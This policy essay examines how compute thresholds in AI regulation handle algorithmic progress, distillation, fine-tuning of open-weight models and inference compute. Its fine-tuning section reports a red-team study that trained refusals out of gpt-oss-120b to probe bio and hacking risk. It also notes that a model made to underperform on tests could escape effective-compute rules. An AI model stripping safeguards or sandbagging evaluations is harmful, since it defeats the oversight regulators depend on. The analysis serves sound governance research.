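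A regulator also has to decide whether the threshold should keep covering models with a fixed capability or only the leading models. The first goal requires lowering it as methods improve, and the second requires raising it as developers spend more. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but models with any given skill would go unregulated sooner.

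### Whether small developers gain as much

The 3x and 6x estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach.

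They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla recipe for balancing parameters and text, and 2.6-fold to everything else they included. The combined gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year. At small scales, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold over the same period, or about 1.5x a year.

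If this is right, new algorithms help large developers much more than small ones, and a threshold becomes outdated more slowly for small training runs than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress, since developers need large runs to discover such methods and to benefit from them.

The evidence is thin, though. According to the Epoch AI post, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on better data or post-training, and their study stops in 2023.

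*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation. Researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because budgets were growing. If a treaty capped compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, so the past pattern may be a poor guide to progress under a cap.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, in December 2024. According to its technical report (DeepSeek, 2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

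The hardware figures are consistent with this. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800s, which implies about 340 trillion operations per chip per second. That is about 35% of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit numbers and about 17% for 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mixture of 8-bit and more precise arithmetic.

DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed all other open models and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it was slightly behind Claude on software engineering. The open models included Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier and trained with over 11 times as much compute. If that difference reflected the general trend, efficiency would be improving more than 300-fold a year. It's much more likely that Llama was an inefficient model to compare with.

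Some of V3's new techniques don't affect a compute threshold. DeepSeek trained with 8-bit arithmetic on an unusually large scale and had its chips exchange data while they were calculating. Both saved time and money but didn't reduce the number of operations.

The mixture-of-experts design does reduce the count, because a dense model of the same size would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 18 times as much. The gain in efficiency is smaller than that, since the dense model would probably have been more capable, and Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from such designs at only about twofold. DeepSeek also developed a new way of balancing work between the experts and trained the model to predict several tokens at once. In post-training, it used outputs from its R1 models to teach V3 to reason, and these figures don't include the R1 models' own compute.

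Reports of the model's low cost need similar care. DeepSeek calculated its figure of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and it left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

A critic of compute thresholds can fairly say that the EU's threshold covered Llama but not V3, a better model. Even a tenfold safety margin wouldn't have helped. A regulator worried about Llama's level of ability, reached at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have set the threshold at 3.8 × 10^24, and V3 would still have been below it. A defender can answer that V3 only caught up with models that richer companies had released months before, so regulators could already have examined those models and known what to expect from a cheaper one.

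### New capabilities still appear first at high compute

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, develop the defender's answer into a general argument. They define efficiency by what a given amount of money can achieve, so it includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. Greater efficiency has an access effect, which lets more people reach an existing level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021. Greater efficiency also has a performance effect, which lets everyone, including the largest spenders, achieve more with the same budget. The leaders therefore stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

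This is a good argument for a filter that gives early warning. If regulators examine the largest models, they can learn of a dangerous skill while few people have it and prepare before it spreads. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders could use the leading models to find and fix vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. But at the rates in the table, the compute needed for the skill could fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in as little as seven months, which is a short time to secure a power grid.

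It is less reassuring about harms that are hard to defend against, such as those from biotechnology, where Pilz and colleagues say attackers may have a large advantage. A model that can help make a pathogen doesn't become safer because a richer company has a better one. They claim only that oversight of the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and note that developers can shorten that time by releasing a model's parameters, which lets others skip the cost of training.

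The argument is about which developer uses the most compute, whereas a threshold applies to individual models. OpenAI, which uses a lot of compute, was still first with GPT-5, as the argument predicts, but it had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the weaker GPT-4.5. A regulator who wants early warning should therefore also look at smaller models from companies that have trained very large ones.

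A ceiling removes most of this protection. If nobody may train above 10^25 FLOP, the largest spenders can't use their budgets to stay ahead, and every model just below the ceiling becomes more capable as methods improve. Barnett concludes that the authorities would have to keep lowering the limit and restrict research into better algorithms. Eventually, small clusters that nobody monitors would be enough to reach the capabilities the ceiling was meant to prevent. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving 3x a year, a year of training on that cluster would be enough for a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP after 3.8 years, or after 1.5 years if it kept improving 16x a year.

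### Counting effective compute instead

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for improvements in methods since a reference date. In principle, using it corrects the threshold automatically, because a model built with better methods gets a higher count.

The multiplier used to correct for algorithmic progress can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a rule applies above 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, with 2024 as the reference date, and a developer proves that it trained a model in 2026 with exactly 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, the model's effective compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. If they become 6x more efficient each year, it is 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above it. The proof covers the training compute but not the rate of improvement, which nobody has proved.

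A multiplier based only on the date also ignores the 41-fold gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between models. A separate multiplier for each model would be fairer, but it would make the proof of compute pointless. With the 2025 formula for capability, and b₀ as the quality of methods on the reference date, a model's effective compute is:

effective compute = F × e^((b − b₀) ÷ k)

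The only way to find b is to test the model and subtract the part of its score that compute explains, so b = C − k × ln F. Substituting this gives:

effective compute = e^((C − b₀) ÷ k)

The training compute F has cancelled out, leaving only the capability score in different units. The result therefore tracks measured capability perfectly, and a developer could lower it by making the model do badly on tests.

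A developer could instead estimate the multiplier by training small models with old and new methods and comparing their losses. A verifier could repeat those experiments with little compute. But if gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, small experiments could badly understate the multiplier for a large model. The multiplier also depends on the reference architecture. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that as training budgets grow, mixture-of-experts transformers gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary transformers.

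Effective compute is still useful inside a company, for example to decide when a model has improved enough to need new tests. For a rule that outsiders must enforce, a published multiplier that depends only on the date would be better, since anyone can check the arithmetic. This is equivalent to lowering the ordinary threshold on a schedule. The regulator could calculate the rate from its own half-yearly comparison of capability and compute, using the method of the 2025 estimate. The rate would still be uncertain, and the regulator would have to revise it as new models came out, but developers would know in advance what compute count they had to stay below.

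## Accounting for distillation from stronger models

A developer can also save training compute through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) that already has the abilities the developer wants. The student's compute count can then be far lower than its abilities would suggest, because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

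### How a student learns from its teacher

In the original form of distillation, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary training shows the model only the word that came next. A teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 8% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana", and the student trains to match the whole list by minimising this quantity:

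loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for a token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when p and q are identical. The student learns from a single sentence that Sydney is a plausible mistake and that banana is nonsense, which might otherwise take many texts. But this method requires the teacher's full list of probabilities, so developers mostly use it with their own models or with open-weight ones.

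In the other form, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. The developer only needs to send questions and save the replies, so this also works with a competitor's chatbot.

The student avoids much of the computation needed to train the teacher. The teacher learned from trillions of tokens of uneven web text, while the student learns from the teacher's answers, which are cleaner and more to the point. In reinforcement learning, the teacher may need a hundred attempts to find one good solution, but the student trains only on that solution.

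### DeepSeek-R1's students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six models distilled from its reasoning model R1 and built on existing Qwen and Llama models. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of which were reasoning problems with worked solutions, and used no reinforcement learning. The distilled model based on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model scored only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

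The distillation probably took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student trained on each one twice, it took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as pre-training, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over 400 times the figure for distillation.

The saving on total compute was much smaller. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the pre-training of R1's base model. The models distilled from R1 show that a developer with a good base model can add reasoning ability with almost no extra compute, but they don't show that the base model's pre-training is unnecessary.

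### How much compute distillation saves

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that distillation can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. They base this mainly on the relative sizes of student and teacher models. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, while DistilBERT is only 40% smaller. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, took about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, one of its two teachers.

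To measure the saving, it is fairer to compare a student with an ordinary model that performs equally well than to compare its size with its teacher's, because the student may also be less capable than the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos plot one such comparison, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings. A tenfold saving therefore looks more like an upper limit than a typical value, at least for general ability.

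They also cover two related techniques for reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a student learns from trained agents but is free to surpass them. In one experiment, the student needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch. "Reincarnation" reuses an earlier agent to speed up training a new one. It cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new agent only had to match the old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better.

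All these figures leave out the teacher's compute. Researchers at Apple, who fitted scaling laws for distillation in 2025, found that it beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or will be used for many students. Even then, the advantage holds only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training generally uses compute better. Distillation thus often reduces the compute that is counted without reducing the total.

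### What a student fails to inherit

Distillation tends to transfer a teacher model's style more easily than its knowledge. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the student models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the student models barely improved on tasks that the training examples hardly covered, including tests of factual knowledge.

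A few billion tokens of a teacher model's answers can't contain everything the teacher learned from trillions. Distillation works best for skills that the answers demonstrate step by step, such as mathematics or programming. The limit on what distillation transfers therefore does little to reassure a regulator, who may worry more about one such skill than about the breadth of a model's knowledge.

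A student may also lack its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the protections that stop the original from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. It gives no test results, but the claim is plausible, because a student learns to refuse only if its training data contain refusals, and a developer who wants capability can leave those out. A student could therefore be more dangerous than its teacher even if it is less capable.

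### The disputes of 2026

Anthropic made that argument in February, when it accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. It says the companies targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

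OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that Anthropic has since described further attempts by seven laboratories based in China.

In September, the US government broadened the accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

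China's commerce ministry rejected the charges the next day. It called them groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*.

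Outsiders can't easily check these accusations. Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses and favours export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, months after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the advisory's dates would still be wrong.

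The dispute matters for compute rules even if nobody broke any terms of service. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. If they are right that V3 learned from American models, some of its apparent efficiency came from those models' training and not from better algorithms. Even if the published operation count is accurate, it could lead regulators to underestimate the compute such a model requires.

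### Whether to count the teacher's training

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, and the training data include 10 billion tokens generated by a teacher model. (The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would yield about that many at 600 tokens each.) The teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 400 billion parameters for each token. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 400 billion × 10 billion, or 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

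If the developer counts only the compute the teacher used to generate the data, the total rises by 0.16%, to 5.008 × 10^24 FLOP. This is roughly the European Commission's approach, which counts the generation of private synthetic data but not the training of the larger model. It avoids counting the same training run many times, but it barely corrects for distillation. The teacher would have to generate over 6 trillion tokens to push this student over the EU threshold.

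Adding a share of the teacher's training compute to the student's total wouldn't change much either. If the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens for all its users over its lifetime, the student's 10 billion are a thousandth of them, and a thousandth of the teacher's training compute is 10^23 FLOP. The student's total would still be only 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting the teacher's training in full gives 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, about 21 times the student's own compute. That puts the student over both the EU threshold and the 10^26 threshold used in American state laws. This total surely overstates what the student can do, since training on 10 billion of the teacher's tokens does not give it all of the teacher's abilities. The rule also needs a minimum amount of teacher-written text, because the web now contains so much AI writing that almost any new model will have trained on some. A developer who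 used a competitor's closed model usually doesn't know how much compute went into it.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a simpler version, in which a student falls under the rule whenever its teacher is above the threshold, so the regulator doesn't need the teacher's exact count. This would also deal with what they call an "incognito" teacher, a model that a company trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses only to produce students below it. But it would not cover a student that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP and whose teacher used 8 × 10^24, although together they used more than 10^25.

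Their alternative is to lower the threshold for distilled models by the factor that distillation saves in compute, which is equivalent to multiplying the student's count by that factor. With a factor of ten, the EU threshold for distilled models would be 10^24 FLOP, and the student in the example would be well above it. With the factor of 2.5 from their direct comparison, the threshold would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student would only just exceed it. A student with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the first threshold but not the second. A fixed factor is also the same for every student, regardless of how strong its teacher was or how much of its data was distilled text.

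| Rule | Student's count in FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the writing of the tokens | 5.008 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Add a share of the teacher's training | 5.1 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Multiply by 2.5 | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Multiply by 10 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Add all of the teacher's training | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Inheriting the teacher's status seems the best of these rules for a filter, provided that it applies only above some minimum amount of distilled text. The rule catches too many models, but that is acceptable in a filter. Pistillo and Villalobos consider the burden on regulators manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. They also warn that this number could grow quickly because distillation is cheap, noting that a team of six developed Orca.

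### New York's clause on distilled models

A legislature can also name distilled models in the law without changing how it counts compute. New York did this in its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, or one produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An earlier print of the bill had no minimum cost for distilled models.

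The clause would have been hard to apply because its $5 million minimum counted only the cost of the final training run. At $1.80 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the student model in the example would cost about $6.3 million to train and would be covered, but with more efficient use of the chips it could cost less than the minimum. If the final run meant only the distillation stage, a student like DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $2,000.

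The definition of distillation was also narrow, requiring a supervised learning technique and a smaller student model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This would exclude a student as large as its teacher and, arguably, one that used the teacher only to grade its attempts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way.

The duties also applied only to "large developers", meaning those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. A start-up that distilled one model for $6 million would have had no duties. The clause would mostly have applied to large companies that distilled their own models.

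New York's distillation clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million minimum and matched the definition to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

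Under the new text from the New York State Senate (2026), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. It therefore includes the operations used for the model a student started from, but not those used for a separate teacher that wrote its training text. The student in the example would reach about a twentieth of the threshold.

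The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, would leave the same gap. It defines a frontier model in almost the same way, without mentioning distillation. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so they would need a new law to set a stricter threshold for distilled models.

### Why a proof of compute does not reveal the teacher

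Suppose the student's developer gives the regulator a perfect cryptographic proof that the training run took 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The proof covers the operations performed on the training text and would be equally valid whether people or a stronger model wrote that text. Committing to the dataset beforehand would only stop the developer from swapping the data later.

The operator of a teacher model could sign every answer so that an honest developer could prove where its data came from, but a dishonest developer would remove the signatures. Compute accounting on the developer's own chips doesn't help if the teacher ran in another company's data centre. Ansari found a lack of independent checks in the EU, the US and the UK, and that lack extends to distillation.

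The teacher model's developer holds most of the useful evidence. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. But developers can avoid leaving these traces. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some foreign developers buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. It also cites a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so developers can run it on their own machines, and Moonshot would have no record of that use.

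A regulator can account for distillation more easily when the teacher and the student belong to the same company. It can require the company to declare every large training run, including runs for models it never releases, and the methods for finding hidden runs then apply to the teacher too. But the company might keep the teacher abroad. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a company that trains a teacher above the EU threshold, never markets it in the EU, and sells only a student below the threshold there. Harned doubts that this would work, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model as high-impact based on benchmarks and other technical evidence. The regulator would then have to test what the student can do instead of relying on training compute.

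## Accounting for fine-tuning of released models

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and train it further, without having to distill its abilities from its answers. The developer has already done the compute-intensive part of the training, so the extra run may fall far below any compute threshold.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so fine-tuning it with 1% as much compute would take 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-3. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would finish in about three months, and renting them at $1.80 an hour each would cost about $480,000. Shavit's inspections become very burdensome for runs that small, and inspectors might not know about a cluster of 128 chips.

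### How much compute fine-tuning takes

The 1% figure comes from Heim and Koessler, who in 2024 knew of almost no cases where fine-tuning took more than 14% of the compute used for pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it usually takes less than 1%, and sometimes less than 0.01%. At 0.01%, the 128 chips would fine-tune Llama in less than a day.

Developers now spend a much larger share on post-training their own models. R1-Zero's one-fifth was already above the 2024 maximum.

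There is less evidence about people who modify somebody else's model. In July 2025, the European Commission thought that few of them used as much as a third of the original compute, though it expected more to do so in future. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that a well-funded attacker might spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on chips. At the price above, $1 million buys about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and $10 million about 8 × 10^24, or 2% and 21% of the compute used to train Llama.

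### What fine-tuning changes

Pistillo and Villalobos cite research on models' inner workings that found fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms a model already has. General ability therefore tends to change little, but scores on narrow tasks can rise substantially. One of their examples is Minerva, which was fine-tuned for mathematics with less than 10% of its original training compute. They also mention an exception, a training method that greatly improved performance on a range of tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

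Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues tested how much further an attacker could go with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They used more reinforcement learning to train a near-final version not to refuse requests. It then refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks.

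They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser better. The released model had scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

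The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On separate tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average.

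The training for hacking achieved much less. The researchers used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but the improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Without hints, the model also failed every simulated attack on a computer network. It had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

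Fine-tuning with little compute therefore seems to add most where a model already has an ability that is being suppressed. If so, the danger depends mainly on the base model and will grow as open-weight models improve. A reassuring result for a model that was weaker than o3 in 2025 is little evidence that a stronger one would be safe.

The study also has limits that could make its result too reassuring. OpenAI was testing its own model, and the findings contributed to its decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues say their training data were fairly limited and their tools simple. They didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training, although they suspect this could have helped an attacker more than reinforcement learning did.

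### Enlarging a trained model

Someone with a small trained model can also use its parameters as part of a larger model, add new parameters and continue training, which is called model expansion. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from random parameters.

Pistillo and Villalobos collect estimates that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The highest figure is for an image-recognition model. The same method saved only 39% on BERT, an early language model, and another method saved 22% on a version of GPT-2. These models are tiny by current standards, so the saving for frontier models could be quite different.

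Suppose a model would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch. If expansion saved 50% of that compute, it would take 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. If it saved 20%, it would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and stay above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

Expansion hardly seems to need a separate rule. Even a 76% saving in compute is only about a factor of four, while Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between ordinary models. A regulator who leaves enough margin for that gap has already allowed for expansion.

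### Where the rules draw the line

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

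The one-third test is only indicative, and it doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes always count as part of the same model. The Commission made the test relative because training on a given amount of new text takes more compute for a larger model.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties for the result. That threshold is 30% of the compute for a base model of 10^26 operations, close to the European third. But it did not apply to smaller base models, so a company could have added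 5 × 10^25 operations to a model of 9 × 10^25 without triggering it.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a third approach for the now-defunct US executive order, in which fine-tuning would count towards the threshold once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They wanted to separate disguised retraining from routine fine-tuning, which is far too common to track. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

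They chose 15% because they calculated that 14.4% more training compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, which they took as the smallest detectable improvement. (The resemblance to the 14% maximum from 2024 is a coincidence.) The calculation appears to be wrong because it assumes training can remove all of the loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, 14.4% more compute lowers the loss of a 10^24 FLOP model by less than 0.2%, and a 2% reduction takes about six times the compute. A test based on general loss would also miss gains in the narrow skills that fine-tuning improves most. The 15% threshold may still be convenient, but it doesn't mark the point where new abilities appear.

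For Llama 3.1 405B, the three lines compare as follows:

| Rule | Fine-tuning compute needed to cross the line | Approximate cost | Multiple of a 1% fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% proposal | 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $7 million | 15 |
| EU one-third test | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $16 million | 33 |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but only for base models above 10^26 | $38 million | 79 |

The 1% fine-tune is far below every compute threshold. Even an attacker who spent $10 million would stay under the European threshold. Lowering the thresholds enough to include such runs would burden thousands of hobbyists and small companies, and criminals still wouldn't report their runs.

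### Making the original developer responsible

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the law doesn't need to catch small fine-tuning runs, because it can require the original developer to consider them before release, when the developer can still keep the weights private.

SB 1047 would have required developers to explain how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It would also have barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An earlier version, which a California Senate committee analysed, treated a hazardous capability as present even if it would appear only after fine-tuning.

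However, the final bill's definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap fine-tuning that an attacker would be most likely to use, even though the duty to test for modifications had no minimum cost.

OpenAI voluntarily accepted the principle that rigorous testing of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The company's internal safety advisers reviewed the fine-tuning study and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level in biology or hacking.

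A compute threshold works well for deciding who must carry out such tests. The regulator needs to know only the base model's compute, which a cooperative developer can document, and doesn't have to measure the attacker's. The developer also knows the model and probably has better training tools than most attackers, so its tests may come close to the worst an attacker could do.

The European rules divide responsibility according to the size of the change. The Commission justifies its one-third test partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect systemic risk. By that reasoning, the original provider remains responsible for smaller changes. But compute is a poor guide to what a developer can foresee, because a small run on unusual data may have less predictable effects than a large run on ordinary text.

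### When testing before release is not enough

A base model may be below the compute threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 was. DeepSeek would therefore not have to test it for systemic risk on the basis of compute alone. A company that spent about $1.4 million on fine-tuning it could meet the one-third test, but would then take on only the ordinary duties of a provider, such as documentation and a copyright policy.

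The European rules also leave a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2.5 × 10^24. The total compute is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. But the fine-tuning took less than a third of the original compute, so the second company would not normally count as a provider. The first company's model is still below the threshold, so neither company would have to assess systemic risk unless the Commission intervened.

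The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer a model in the EU, but not to a developer that has clearly excluded the EU market. If another company builds that developer's model into a product for sale in the EU, that company takes on the duties. But an attacker can download the weights from a foreign website and use them without selling a product. The Commission can fine a provider and order it to recall a model, but it can't delete copies already downloaded.

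New methods may also appear after release. Wallace and colleagues list several that they did not fully explore, including more elaborate tools and combinations with other models. Both the AI Act and SB 1047 provide for developers to keep reassessing their models. A developer that discovers a new danger in a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw access, but with an open-weight model it can only warn people. SB 1047's shutdown requirement likewise covered only the copies a developer controlled. Tests of open-weight models therefore have to allow for methods nobody has thought of yet, which is a reason to demand a wider safety margin than for closed models.

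Developers may also compare a new model only with those already available. OpenAI gave weight to the fact that, on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each one added little. A regulator can prevent this by also setting an absolute limit on how capable an open-weight model can be after fine-tuning.

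Fine-tuning would be a harder problem for a treaty that capped training compute. If a state could publish the weights of a model trained just below the cap, anyone with a small cluster could train it further and push the total over. Inspectors would have little chance of detecting this extra training, so the treaty would have to restrict the release of weights as well as the size of training runs.

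## Accounting for compute spent when the model is used

People can improve a trained model's results without fine-tuning it or otherwise changing its parameters, by letting it do more computation on each task. Running a trained model is called inference. The EU and American thresholds exclude the compute that users spend on inference, so a model's official count stays the same however much the extra computation improves its results.

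### How the same parameters give better results

The simplest way to spend more computation on a question is to have the model write more tokens before it answers. The model can then split a problem into steps, build on earlier results, and sometimes notice a mistake and go back. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier models gained little from writing more tokens. The method became effective once developers added reasoning training.

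A model can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. But the right answer still has to be picked out. Software can do this for a program that must pass certain tests, or for an attack that must get into a computer. Without such a check, the usual substitute is to take the most common answer, which fails if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

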